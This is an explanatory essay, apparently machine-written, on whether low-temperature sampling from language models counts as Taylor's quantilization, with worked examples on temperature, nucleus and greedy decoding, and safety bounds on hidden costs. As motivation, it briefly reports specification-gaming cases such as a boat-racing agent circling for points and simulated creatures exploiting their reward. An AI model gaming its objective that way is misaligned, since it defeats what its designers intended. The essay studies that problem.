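# Is Low-Temperature Sampling a Form of Quantilization? Selecting by Likelihood and Selecting by Utility in Models That Imitate People

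## What do low-temperature sampling and quantilization each do?

Low-temperature sampling is a common way of generating text from a language model. It raises the probability of words the model rates as likely and lowers the probability of unlikely ones. Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization in 2015 as part of AI safety research. A quantilizer is an agent that chooses at random among the better-scoring actions in a trusted distribution, usually a distribution of things a person might do. The LessWrong wiki entry *Quantilization* describes it as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

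Low-temperature sampling and quantilization look related because both start from a distribution of human-like behaviour and keep a narrower part of it. Quantilization also has a proven limit on how much unforeseen harm the narrowing can add. If lowering the temperature were a kind of quantilization, any model that imitates people and runs at a low temperature would already be using a safety technique from the theory literature. Whether it is depends on the details of both procedures, and people often get one detail of temperature wrong.

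### From next tokens to whole outputs

An *imitator* is a model trained to predict what people would write or do, with no reward for results. Language models start out as imitators. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that, given a stretch of human text (the *context*), it assigns more probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. A model can be trained on game records in the same way, with moves in place of words. This training doesn't measure whether the text was true or whether the move won. Commercial chatbots are then trained further on rewards, so their probabilities are no longer simply forecasts of what a person would write.

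Given a context, the imitator produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the context, and repeats. The probability of a whole output *x*, made of tokens *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, is therefore a product:

$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where *x*₍<t₎ stands for everything before token *t*, the original context included. This *p*, the imitator's probabilities before any selection, is the *base distribution*, and *p*(*x*) is the *likelihood* of the output. Likelihoods of long outputs are tiny. If each of 200 tokens has probability 0.8, the whole has a likelihood of about 4 in 10²⁰, even though nothing in it was surprising. Researchers usually work with the logarithm, the *log-likelihood*, which turns the product into a sum.

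*Temperature* is a number *T* that reshapes each next-token distribution before the draw. It raises every probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

$$p_T(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})^{1/T}}{\sum_{v} p(v \mid x_{<t})^{1/T}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over the vocabulary. At *T* = 1 nothing changes. Above 1 the distribution flattens, and below 1 it sharpens. A token twice as probable as its rival at *T* = 1 is four times as probable at *T* = 0.5 and sixteen times as probable at *T* = 0.25. As *T* approaches zero all the probability goes to the top token, and the procedure becomes *greedy decoding*: take the most probable token at every step. (If two tokens tie for first place, the program needs some rule for breaking the tie.)

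In an invented example, an imitator trained on human chess games gives 60% to recapturing a piece, 30% to a retreat, 9% to a pawn push and 1% to a sacrifice. At *T* = 0.5, the recapture rises to 79%, while the retreat falls to 20%, the pawn push to 2% and the sacrifice to about 1 in 4,600. The same arithmetic applies to any such model. At a given temperature, the new probabilities depend only on how often people make each move in that position.

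### Sharpening tokens is different from sharpening outputs

A single chess move is one choice. A paragraph or a proof is hundreds of choices in a row, and then "favour what the model finds likely" can mean two different things. One is to apply the temperature formula at every token. The other is to sharpen the distribution over complete outputs in one go, which gives the *power distribution*:

$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y} p(y)^{\alpha}}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

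with the sum now running over every complete output *y* the model could produce. It is tempting to suppose that setting α = 1/*T* makes these the same thing, since raising every factor of a product to a power raises the product to that power. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, call this a common misconception and prove it false.

For example, suppose every output has two tokens, and the first is either *a* or *b*. Only one token can follow *a*, and that complete output has probability 0.40. Three different tokens can follow *b*, and each of those complete outputs has probability 0.20. The imitator therefore starts with *b* 60% of the time, although the most probable complete output, the *mode*, starts with *a*.

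With α = 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5, the power distribution squares the probability of each complete output. The one beginning with *a* gets a weight of 0.40² = 0.16, and the three beginning with *b* get 0.20² = 0.04 each, or 0.12 together. After rescaling, an output starts with *a* 57% of the time. Token-level tempering instead squares the first-token probabilities, which gives 0.40² = 0.16 for *a* and 0.60² = 0.36 for *b*, so an output starts with *a* only 31% of the time. The gap widens as α increases.

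| α (temperature 1/α) | Power distribution: starts with *a* | Token-level tempering: starts with *a* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (*T* = 1) | 40% | 40% |
| 2 (*T* = 0.5) | 57% | 31% |
| 4 (*T* = 0.25) | 84% | 16% |
| limit (*T* → 0) | 100% | 0% |

The bottom right-hand cell shows greedy decoding, which picks *b* because 0.60 is greater than 0.40. The resulting output has probability 0.20, although another output has probability 0.40. *Local Normalization Distortion and the Thermodynamic Formalism of Decoding Strategies* (Kempton and Burrell, 2025) proves the general result that, as sharpening increases without limit, token-level tempering tends to the greedy output and whole-output sharpening tends to the mode.

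Karan and Du trace the difference between the power distribution and token-level tempering to the order of two operations. To weight a first token, the power distribution raises the probability of each possible continuation to the power α and then adds the results. Token-level tempering adds the probabilities first and then raises the sum to the power α. It therefore favors tokens with many continuations, even if none is very probable, while the power distribution favors tokens with a few very probable ones.

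Tempering raises every factor in the product to the power α, then rescales at each step by dividing by a new denominator that depends on the tokens already chosen. This rescaling is the source of Kempton and Burrell's phrase "local normalization." After *a*, which has a single certain continuation, the second denominator is 1. After *b*, which has three equally probable continuations, it is 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3, and dividing by 1/3 triples the weight of every output that begins with *b*. In general, tempering gives extra weight to openings after which the model is unsure what comes next. The power distribution divides all outputs by the same denominator, so no opening gets extra weight this way.

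Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, a follow-up to Karan and Du's paper with the same main title, show that the power distribution and the one produced by token-level tempering can be arbitrarily far apart, even for outputs of two tokens. If the 0.60 behind *b* in the example above were split among a thousand continuations instead of three, and α were 10, samples from the power distribution would practically always start with *a*, while those from token-level tempering would do so less than 2% of the time.

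*Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023) had already described ordinary temperature as myopic and proposed a method for tempering the joint distribution over whole outputs. Ordinary temperature remains in use because it needs little computation, just one pass through the vocabulary per token. The denominator of the power distribution is a sum over every possible output, and the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with length.

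Karan and Du get around the sum with a method from statistical physics, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. Generate an output.
2. Pick a position in it at random, keep everything before that position, and generate the rest again.
3. Compare the likelihoods of the old and new versions, and on that basis either keep the new one or go back to the old one.
4. Repeat many times.

The comparison needs only the ratio of two likelihoods, so the denominator that is impossible to compute cancels. In the simplest variant, where the imitator regenerates part of the text at *T* = 1, the program accepts the new version with probability (*p*(new)/*p*(old))^(α−1), or always if the new version is likelier. At α = 2, a rewrite half as likely as the original is accepted half the time. If the program runs long enough, it yields samples from the power distribution. In practice, Karan and Du extend the output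 one block at a time and run the procedure after each extension, because starting from scratch on a long text could take far too many steps.

Zhou and colleagues found that a random cutting point is usually a poor one. A few early tokens determine whether a proof uses induction or contradiction, and cutting later changes only the details. Their version cuts where the model's uncertainty about the next token has just jumped, since a jump often marks a real decision. Both groups did this work because power sampling improves scores on reasoning benchmarks, which is a separate question from what distribution it samples from.

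*Likelihood sharpening* here means any procedure that shifts probability towards outputs that already have high probability under the model. Ordinary temperature fits this definition only loosely, because it can make the most likely complete output less likely. In the two-token example, a temperature of 0.5 cut that output's probability from 40% to 31%. A quantilizer ranks complete actions, and the natural counterpart of an action is a complete output, so the power distribution allows a cleaner comparison with quantilizers than low temperature does, even though low temperature is what people use in practice.

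### Taylor's quantilizer

Taylor was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, and she started from a standard model of an ideal agent, the *expected utility maximizer*. This agent has a *utility function* *U*, which scores how good the results of an action are. For each action, it averages the score over the possible consequences, weighted by their probabilities, and it takes the action with the highest average. Problems arise when the score leaves something out. MIRI's *New paper*, the 2015 post announcing Taylor's work, gives the example of a maximizer told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Another of its examples is a system built to cure cancer that lowers cancer rates by giving people some other terminal illness.

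Those cases are hypothetical, but smaller ones have happened. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) lists several from the machine learning literature. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a program trained to maximize its score sailed in a small circle, hitting the same boost over and over, and never finished the race. Simulated creatures meant to evolve to walk fast grew large legs and fell over. In each case, the score measured performance fairly well for ordinary ways of doing the task but very badly for extreme ones.

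Taylor (2016), in *Another view of quantilizers*, connects this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. Suppose the utility function is only an estimate of what the designers want, and they know only that it does not overestimate by much on average over the actions people ordinarily take. The estimate could still be far too high for a rare action. An action that people take one time in a million could be worse than its score by a million units and add only one unit to the average error. A maximizer picks the action with the highest score, however rare it is, so nothing stops it from choosing such an action.

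Her remedy was to stop the agent from concentrating on rare actions. It needs a base distribution over actions, and the suggestion in the announcement is to weight actions by how likely a human is to perform them. In the notation used so far, this is an imitator's *p*. A *quantilizer* with parameter *q* then works as follows. It ranks the actions by expected utility, best first. It goes down the list until the actions it has passed account for a fraction *q* of the base probability. Then it draws one of them at random, in proportion to how common they were to begin with:

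$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} p(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ ranks above the cut-off} \\ \text{the remaining probability} & \text{if } a \text{ sits at the cut-off} \\ 0 & \text{if } a \text{ ranks below it} \end{cases}$$

The middle line only handles an action that straddles the boundary. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the best tenth of what people would do, and a 0.01-quantilizer from the best hundredth. No action becomes more than 1/*q* times as frequent as it was, and Taylor's bound on unforeseen harm follows from this limit.

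At *q* = 1 the quantilizer discards no actions and is an imitator. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it becomes a maximizer, picking the highest-scoring action available. Carey notes that even in that limit the choice stays within the support of the base distribution, the set of actions to which it gives a probability above zero. The quantilizer therefore can't choose an action that people would never take, however well it scores. This is weak protection with a language model, because the softmax function that produces its probabilities gives every token a probability above zero.

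MIRI presents quantilization as a formal version of *satisficing*, the policy of settling for an action that is good enough. A known problem with plain satisficing is that its definition doesn't rule out building a maximizer and handing the job over to it, which is a very effective way to reach an adequate result. A quantilizer does better so long as the base distribution assigns this action a very low probability because people would rarely do it. The quantilizer will then rarely choose it, even if its expected utility is excellent. This argument depends entirely on the base distribution, so it would be less reassuring for a model that imitates people whose job is to build and deploy maximizers.

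Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, describes the obvious way to build a quantilizer. A developer trains a language model on human writing, gives it a prompt that introduces a good person who wants to accomplish some task, and lets it continue with that person's plan. Drawing a single plan is plain imitation, and the result is about as safe and capable as a random person who fits the description. Drawing many plans, scoring them, and keeping the best one approximates a quantilizer, with *q* getting smaller as the number of draws increases. The scores have to come from somewhere other than the language model, which only supplies the candidate plans.

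### Two ways to narrow the same distribution

We now assume that the sacrifice in the earlier chess position is very strong. The utility function is the expected score of the game, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

| Move | Expected score | Imitator | Temperature 0.5 | 0.1-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recapture | 0.55 | 60% | 78.6% | 90% |
| Retreat | 0.50 | 30% | 19.6% | 0% |
| Pawn push | 0.45 | 9% | 1.8% | 0% |
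| Sacrifice | 0.90 | 1% | 0.02% | 10% |

Both procedures play the recapture more often than people do, and the retreat and the pawn push less often. Someone who watched only those three moves could easily mistake one procedure for the other. They differ on the sacrifice, which low-temperature sampling almost never plays because hardly anyone does, while the quantilizer plays it ten times as often as people do because it wins. If the expected scores changed, say because the sacrifice turned out to have a refutation, the last column would change but the temperature column would not.

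At least one researcher has described language models as quantilizers. In a short remark in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, Ryan Carey, whose 2019 paper supplied the examples of gamed scores, says that models such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, generate human-like text and so "can be modeled as quantilizers", though with very weak guarantees (RyanCarey, 2021). He attributes the weakness to *q*, which he defines as the probability that a human would have written the prompt. On this reading, a prompt filters everything people might write, keeping only the texts that begin with it and making each of them 1/*q* times as probable as before. A quantilizer does the same to the actions above its cut-off. If people would write a given prompt once in a billion texts, the bound allows a billionfold increase in harm, so it gives almost no protection.

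That claim is about prompts, and it would hold equally well at a temperature of 1. Temperature narrows the distribution further after the prompt has narrowed it, and it uses a different rule. A quantilizer uses a utility function to rank actions by their expected results, while low-temperature sampling relies only on the imitator's own probabilities. The question is whether a ranking by probability can replace the ranking by results in Taylor's definition and, if it can, how much of what makes quantilizers attractive would remain.

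## Does sharpening fit the definition of a quantilizer?

An imitator can supply the base distribution in Taylor's definition, and *q* can be any positive number up to 1, so the remaining question is whether likelihood can serve as the ranking. Taylor ranked actions by expected utility, but some restatements of her definition allow other rankings. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* requires only "an ordering over outputs", with a utility function or a loss function as examples. An imitator's training loss on a piece of text is the text's negative log-likelihood, so ranking outputs from lowest loss to highest puts the most likely first. In Carey's version, *U* can be any function that assigns a number to each action, so it can be the action's own probability.

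If any ranking is allowed, simple arithmetic shows whether a sampling method is a quantilizer. The simplest case is a single choice, such as one token or one chess move, where token-level tempering and the power distribution are the same. For example, an imitator might give five actions, A to E, probabilities of 0.40, 0.25, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05.

An action's *density ratio* is how many times more often a procedure picks it than the base distribution does. Dividing Taylor's formula by *p*(*a*) shows that a quantilizer gives every action above the cut-off the same ratio, 1/*q*, and every action below it a ratio of zero. An action at the cut-off gets a ratio between the two.

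### Greedy decoding and nucleus sampling fit

Greedy decoding fits the definition. If we rank the actions by likelihood and set *q* to the probability of the most likely one, here 0.40, the quantilizer keeps only A and picks it with probability 0.40/0.40 = 1. Any smaller *q* gives the same behaviour, because the top *q* of the probability then lies entirely within A. The largest *q* that works is 0.40, and 1/*q* then equals A's actual density ratio, 1/0.40 = 2.5.

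*Nucleus sampling*, or top-p, is another common decoding method. It keeps the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold, and samples only from those. Hewitt's *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* gives one formula for this family of methods, which divides each allowed token's original probability by *Z*, the total probability of the allowed tokens, and assigns zero to every other token. This is Taylor's formula with *q* = *Z*.

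Here *q* is the total probability of the actions the method keeps, which can be more than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, nucleus sampling keeps A, B and C, whose probabilities add up to 0.85, so it is a 0.85-quantilizer. A 0.8-quantilizer with the same ranking would keep the same three actions but give C 18.75% instead of the 23.5% it gets from nucleus sampling. The threshold and *q* can also differ in practice. In one of Hewitt's examples, GPT-2 Large continues the word "Donald" with a threshold of 0.95, and nucleus sampling keeps only "Trump". At that step it is the same as greedy decoding, and *q* is the probability the model gives to "Trump".

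Top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of the likeliest tokens, fits in the same way. So does typical sampling, but it ranks tokens by how close their *surprise* (minus the log-probability) is to the average surprise of the whole distribution. For the five actions, this ranks B first, C second and A third. At a threshold of 0.45, typical sampling would keep B and C and drop A, the most likely action. It would still be a quantilizer in form, with *q* = 0.45.

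### Temperature sampling does not

For a temperature *T*, the density ratio is

$$\frac{p_T(a)}{p(a)} = \frac{p(a)^{1/T - 1}}{\sum_b p(b)^{1/T}}$$

The denominator is the same for every action. When *T* is between 0 and 1, the exponent 1/*T* − 1 is positive, so the ratio increases with *p*(*a*), and actions with different probabilities have different ratios. A quantilizer has at most two positive ratios, 1/*q* and the value at the cut-off, so if at least three of the options have different probabilities, tempering can't be a quantilizer under any ranking. This is true even with ties at the cut-off, because a quantilizer that shares the leftover probability among tied actions in proportion to *p* gives them all the same ratio.

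| Action | Base probability | Ratio, greedy | Ratio, nucleus at 0.8 | Ratio, *T* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 2.50 | 1.18 | 1.45 |
| B | 0.25 | 0 | 1.18 | 0.91 |
| C | 0.20 | 0 | 1.18 | 0.73 |
| D | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| E | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

With only two options, tempering does fit the definition. If their probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.69 and 0.31. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.87 gives the same probabilities, with the less likely option at the cut-off. This exception hardly matters for a language model, which chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

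Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, offer a way to see where the difference comes from. They derive greedy decoding, temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling from a single optimization problem. The decoder picks a distribution *Q* over the next token. It maximizes the expected score that the model gives to the token, minus a penalty that depends on the shape of *Q*, and sometimes under a constraint on which tokens *Q* may use. Without a penalty or a constraint, the answer is greedy decoding. Temperature sampling results when the decoder gets a bonus for *entropy*, a measure of how spread out *Q* is. With the log-likelihood as the score, the problem is

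$$p_T = \arg\max_{Q} \Big[ \sum_a Q(a) \log p(a) + T \, H(Q) \Big], \qquad H(Q) = -\sum_a Q(a) \log Q(a)$$

and the temperature is the weight on the bonus. A quantilizer also solves an optimization problem, but it has a cap in place of the bonus:

$$Q_q = \arg\max_{Q} \sum_a Q(a)\, U(a) \qquad \text{subject to } Q(a) \le \frac{p(a)}{q} \text{ for every } a$$

The solution fills the best action up to its cap, then the next best, and so on until the probability runs out. If *U* = log *p*, both problems maximize the same quantity and differ only in what stops the top action from taking all the probability. The cap makes the density ratio flat and then drops it suddenly to zero, while the entropy bonus makes it slope down without ever reaching zero. It never reaches zero because, as Ji and colleagues show, the marginal gain in entropy from using a token grows without limit as its probability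 approaches zero.

A method can give some actions zero probability and still not be a quantilizer. *Sparsemax*, which also fits their template, penalizes the sum of the squared probabilities, so it can drop unlikely tokens completely. Applied to the log-likelihoods of the five actions with a penalty weight of 1, it drops D and E and gives A, B and C probabilities of 72%, 25% and 3%. The density ratios of A, B and C are all different (1.80, 1.00 and 0.14), so sparsemax isn't a quantilizer here either.

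*Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Khamis and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from much of the same team, replaces the entropy bonus with a *KL penalty*, which grows as *Q* moves away from the model's own distribution. The result is again temperature sampling. If the score is the log-likelihood and the penalty has weight λ, the temperature is λ/(1 + λ), so a weight of 1 gives *T* = 0.5. This soft penalty is λ times the average logarithm of the density ratio over the actions that *Q* picks. A quantilizer instead sets a hard limit on the largest density ratio, so low-temperature sampling belongs with the KL-penalized optimizers.

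There is still an exact connection between tempering and quantilizers. For a single choice, sampling at a temperature below 1 is the same as drawing *q* at random and then running a quantilizer that ranks by likelihood. This follows from the fact that the density ratio falls as one goes down the likelihood ranking, since any such staircase is a sum of flat blocks that all start at the top. For the five actions at *T* = 0.5, the recipe is:

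| Chance | What the sampler then does | *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 21.8% | picks A | 0.40 |
| 11.8% | draws from A and B | 0.65 |
| 30.9% | draws from A, B and C | 0.85 |
| 17.3% | draws from A to D | 0.95 |
| 18.2% | draws from all five | 1 |

No single quantilizer reproduces tempering, but this mixture of quantilizers does. Lowering the temperature moves weight towards the top row, and as the temperature approaches zero, only greedy decoding is left.

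When developers combine temperature with nucleus sampling, the order of the two steps can matter. Tempering the five actions at *T* = 0.5 raises A and B to a combined 81%, so a nucleus threshold of 0.8 keeps only those two, and the result happens to be a quantilizer with *q* of about 0.56. If the sampler instead chooses the nucleus from the original probabilities, it keeps A, B and C. Tempering then gives each of the three a different ratio of tempered to original probability, so the result is not a quantilizer.

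The analysis so far covers a single choice. Over a whole output, even plain nucleus sampling no longer fits the definition, because at every step it divides by the probability mass it kept, and that mass depends on the tokens so far. Suppose a text has three equally likely openings, all of which survive a threshold of 0.9, and that at the next and last step the sampler keeps 100%, 95% or 90% of the probability, depending on the opening. The surviving outputs then have density ratios of 1, 1.05 and 1.11, but a quantilizer allows at most two positive values. The power distribution over whole outputs fails for the same reason as temperature, since its density ratio is proportional to *p*(*x*)^(α−1). Greedy decoding still fits, because a procedure that always returns the same output is a quantilizer under any ranking that puts that output first. That ranking may not be by likelihood, since the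 greedy output is not always the most likely one.

### What the ranking does to expected utility

Now suppose the five actions, A to E, have utilities of 3, 5, 2, 8 and 10, respectively. In this invented case, people mostly do something mediocre and rarely take the best actions.

| Action | Utility | Imitator | *T* = 0.5 | Nucleus at 0.8 | Greedy | 0.15-quantilizer, ranked by utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
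| A | 3 | 40% | 58.2% | 47.1% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 5 | 25% | 22.7% | 29.4% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 2 | 20% | 14.5% | 23.5% | 0% | 0% |
| D | 8 | 10% | 3.6% | 0% | 0% | 66.7% |
| E | 10 | 5% | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| **Expected utility** | | **4.15** | **3.55** | **3.35** | **3.00** | **8.67** |

Plain imitation has an expected utility of 4.15, and every method that favours likely actions does worse. At *T* = 0.5, D and E together fall from 15% of choices to 4.5%, and most of their probability goes to A, which is worth only 3. Lowering the temperature further, to 0.25, brings the expected utility down to 3.22, on the way to 3 for greedy decoding. The utility-ranked quantilizer more than doubles the imitator's score. (The utilities record only what the utility function measures, and D or E could carry hidden costs.)

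The last two columns give the cleanest comparison. A 0.15-quantilizer that ranked by likelihood would always pick A, as greedy decoding does. It would have the same base distribution and *q* as the quantilizer in the last column, but its expected utility would be 3 instead of 8.67, entirely because of the different ranking.

The example is deliberately unfavourable to sharpening. If the same five utilities were assigned in order of likelihood, from 10 for A down to 2 for E, expected utility would rise from 7.40 under plain imitation to 8.49 at *T* = 0.5 and 10 under greedy decoding. Sharpening would still make the same choices as before. Whether it raises or lowers expected utility depends on how utility varies with likelihood.

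### How broadly to use the word

There are still decent reasons to call greedy decoding and nucleus sampling quantilizers. They satisfy the formula, and the limit on the density ratio does not depend on what the ranking measures. A nucleus sampler that keeps 85% of the probability makes no action more than 1.18 times as frequent as it was, just as a utility-ranked 0.85-quantilizer would. This gives some reason to group the two together if that limit is the main reason to care about quantilizers. Ji and colleagues also describe the model's score as the notion of quality that a decoder optimizes, and if likelihood can count as a goal, then a likelihood-ranked quantilizer has a utility function like any other. On this broad reading, temperature sampling falls just short of being a quantilizer because it is a random mixture of them.

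Allowing any ranking makes the definition far too broad. For any set of outputs, we can rank its members first and set *q* to the set's total probability. Sampling from the imitator until it produces a member of the set then counts as quantilizing. A filter that accepts only sentences beginning with a vowel qualifies, and so does a machine that always picks E, with *q* = 0.05. Even the worst action in a list can be the output of a quantilizer that ranks it first. If all of these count, knowing that a system is a quantilizer gives no reason to expect it to be good at anything.

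Changing the base distribution is an even easier way to make temperature fit. Any distribution is a 1-quantilizer of itself, so the tempered distribution can serve as its own base. But the base is supposed to be a distribution that people already trust, and they don't yet have reason to trust the tempered one.

According to MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, a quantilizer's utility function directs the agent towards desirable outcomes "in novel ways", which could make it more useful than a digitized human, while the base distribution directs it towards safer and more predictable strategies. Ranking by likelihood uses the base distribution for both purposes. Such a system can be more predictable than the people it imitates, but it has no way to select for rare good actions, which is why D and E drop out of the nucleus column of the table.

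Nucleus sampling also has a different stated purpose. In Hewitt's account, truncation corrects a flaw in the imitator. The training loss becomes enormous if the model gives almost no probability to a word that then appears, so the model learns to put a little probability on nearly every word, including words that no person would write in that place. Truncation is meant to remove this extra probability and recover the set of words that people might really use. If it worked perfectly, it would produce a better copy of the human distribution without selecting among human actions. Hewitt's evaluation fits this aim because it tested resemblance to human text. Human raters saw the beginning of a real document and two possible later passages, and chose the passage that more plausibly came from the same document. A quantilizer, by contrast, starts from a distribution that already resembles human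 behaviour and deliberately departs from it to get better results.

Under a uniform base distribution, only ranking by utility can favor one action over another. If the imitator gave all five actions a probability of 20%, tempering would change nothing at any temperature above zero, and greedy decoding would have to break a five-way tie. A 0.2-quantilizer ranked by utility would pick E. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) uses this uniform case. It lists quantilizing among decision rules that are *retargetable*, meaning that changing the utility function can redirect them to different outcomes. The same list includes Boltzmann rationality, a rule that picks options with probability proportional to the exponential of a constant times their expected utility. This is the temperature formula with expected utility in place of log-likelihood. As in temperature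 sampling, the probabilities rise smoothly with the score and there is no cut-off, but the rule favors options that score well on whatever utility function its designer chooses.

The missing cut-off, which makes temperature sampling fail the formal test, thus matters less than the use of likelihood in place of expected utility. Switching to nucleus sampling would supply a cut-off, but the five-action system would still pass over D and E. Ranking by expected utility would change what the system selects for, even without a cut-off. The narrow reading, in which a quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility as Taylor wrote, is therefore better. Greedy decoding and token-by-token nucleus sampling have the form of a quantilizer but not its purpose, and low-temperature sampling generally has neither.

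## Does the quantilizer's safety guarantee carry over?

Low-temperature sampling isn't a quantilizer in Taylor's sense, but it could still share the quantilizer's guarantee, because the proof doesn't depend on the ranking. Any procedure with a limited density ratio gets a bound of the same form. Low-temperature sampling has such a limit, though it can be enormous for long outputs.

### The bound on hidden costs

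A *hidden cost* is harm done by an action that the utility function leaves out. Write *c*(*a*) for the hidden cost of action *a*, and assume it is never negative, so that an action can turn out worse than its score but not better. Suppose that a procedure *Q* never picks any action more than *M* times as often as the base distribution *p* does. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a M\,p(a)\,c(a) = M\,\mathbb{E}_p[c]$$

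The middle step replaces each *Q*(*a*) with its largest possible value, which can only increase the sum because no cost is negative. For a quantilizer, *M* is 1/*q*. A 0.1-quantilizer therefore has at most 10 times the expected hidden cost of plain imitation, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. MIRI gives the same figures in its announcement of Taylor's result.

The bound is relative to what people already do, so it is reassuring only if imitating them is fairly safe. If people take an action once in a billion times and it does a trillion units of harm, it adds 1,000 units to the expected harm of imitation. A 0.1-quantilizer could raise that contribution to 10,000. There may be no useful limit on how bad a hidden harm can be, a worry that also appears in the discussion under *Quantilizers and Generative Models*.

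If the cost function could be anything, no multiplier smaller than *M* would be enough to bound the expected cost. All of the harm might come from the action with the highest density ratio, in which case the expected cost is multiplied by exactly that ratio. Information theorists call the logarithm of the largest density ratio the Rényi divergence of order infinity, and *Contraction of Rényi Divergences for Discrete Channels* (2026) describes it as a measure of worst-case distinguishability.

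The more familiar KL divergence is an average, so it can be small even when one ratio is very large. For example, a procedure might give 1% probability to an action that people take once in a billion times, and keep all other actions in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the base is only about 0.15 (in natural-log units), but it takes that action ten million times as often as people do.

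### Why a quantilizer makes the best use of the limit

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer has the highest expected utility of any procedure with the same worst-case guarantee. The guarantee is that expected hidden cost rises by at most a factor of 1/*q*, whatever the cost function. This requires every density ratio to be at most 1/*q*, because otherwise all the harm could come from an action that exceeds the limit. A quantilizer maximizes expected utility under that limit.

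The five-action example from the previous section shows how much sharpening gives up by ignoring utility. Each row below compares a likelihood-based method with the utility-ranked quantilizer that has the same largest density ratio.

| Method | Largest density ratio | Expected utility | Utility of the quantilizer with the same ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 1.00 | 4.15 | 4.15 |
| Nucleus at 0.8 | 1.18 | 3.35 | 4.53 |
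| *T* = 0.5 | 1.45 | 3.55 | 4.96 |
| *T* = 0.25 | 2.05 | 3.22 | 5.77 |
| Greedy | 2.50 | 3.00 | 6.38 |

Moving away from the base distribution adds worst-case risk. The quantilizer gains utility in return, but in this example sharpening takes on the same risk and loses utility. If utility had risen with likelihood, greedy decoding and the quantilizer would both always pick A, and the last row would show no gap.

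The theorem also gives a way to choose *q*. Let *k* be the most hidden harm that plain imitation could cause on average. The quantilizer's true performance, after subtracting hidden harm, is then at least its expected utility minus *k*/*q*. The more harm people's ordinary behaviour might conceal, the less a quantilizer should select. For the five actions with *k* = 0.5, the best choice is *q* = 0.15, which guarantees 5.33, while imitation guarantees 3.65. With *k* = 1, the best choice is *q* = 0.4, which guarantees 3.88. Once *k* exceeds 2.15, the best choice is *q* = 1, which is plain imitation.

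### The limit for a sharpened choice

When sharpening is applied to a single choice, the density ratio is largest for the most likely action. If that action has probability *m*, and α is 1/*T*, the limit is

$$M_\alpha = \frac{m^{\alpha-1}}{\sum_b p(b)^\alpha} \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}$$

The inequality holds because the sum includes the term *m*^α. If there is a single most likely action, the other terms become negligible next to *m*^α as α grows, and the ratio tends to 1/*m*, the value for greedy decoding. For the five actions at *T* = 0.5, the sum of the squared probabilities is 0.275, so the ratio is 0.40/0.275, or about 1.45.

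So the guarantee carries over to a single choice, and it can be strong. If the imitator gives its top option a probability of 99%, sampling at a temperature below 1 can raise expected hidden cost by at most about 1%. The guarantee is weakest for greedy decoding when the model is unsure. If the top option has a probability of 2%, always picking it could multiply expected hidden cost by 50.

Greedy decoding still has the smallest density ratio of any deterministic policy for a single choice. A policy that always takes action *a* has a ratio of 1/*p*(*a*), which is 2.5 for A and 20 for E. A designer who wants a system to do the same thing every time, and who knows nothing about where the hidden costs are, should therefore pick the most common action. This is probably the best argument for greedy decoding in Taylor's framework.

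The argument fails when actions form a continuum, as steering angles do. Carey points out that every exact action then has probability zero, so any policy that settles on a single action has no bound. This includes a policy that chooses the action with the best compromise between utility and resemblance to the demonstrations. Sampling at a temperature above zero can keep a bound. If human steering angles follow a normal distribution, sharpening produces a narrower normal distribution, and the largest density ratio is the square root of α. This ratio is 1.41 at *T* = 0.5 and 10 at *T* = 0.01, and it grows without limit as the temperature approaches zero.

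### Rare harms and common harms

Each procedure's bound covers its worst case, and the worst cases differ. Suppose that in the five-action example only the rare action E has a hidden cost, of 30. Alternatively, suppose that only the common action A has a hidden cost, of 1.

| | Imitator | *T* = 0.5 | Greedy | 0.15-quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 4.15 | 3.55 | 3.00 | 8.67 |
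| Hidden cost if E costs 30 | 1.50 | 0.27 | 0 | 10.00 |
| Utility minus that cost | 2.65 | 3.28 | 3.00 | −1.33 |
| Hidden cost if A costs 1 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Utility minus that cost | 3.75 | 2.97 | 2.00 | 8.67 |

When the harm is on E, the quantilizer has the highest apparent score but the worst true result. Its hidden harm is 10, exactly the maximum under Taylor's theorem (1.5 divided by 0.15). Sharpening cuts the harm by more than four-fifths, which outweighs the utility it loses, so both *T* = 0.5 and greedy decoding beat plain imitation. When the harm is on A, the quantilizer avoids it completely, while greedy decoding multiplies it by 2.5, also the maximum under its own bound.

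Sharpening makes rare harms rarer and common harms more common. At *T* = 0.5, an action becomes more frequent only if its base probability is above the sum of the squared base probabilities, which is 0.275 here. Only A is above that.

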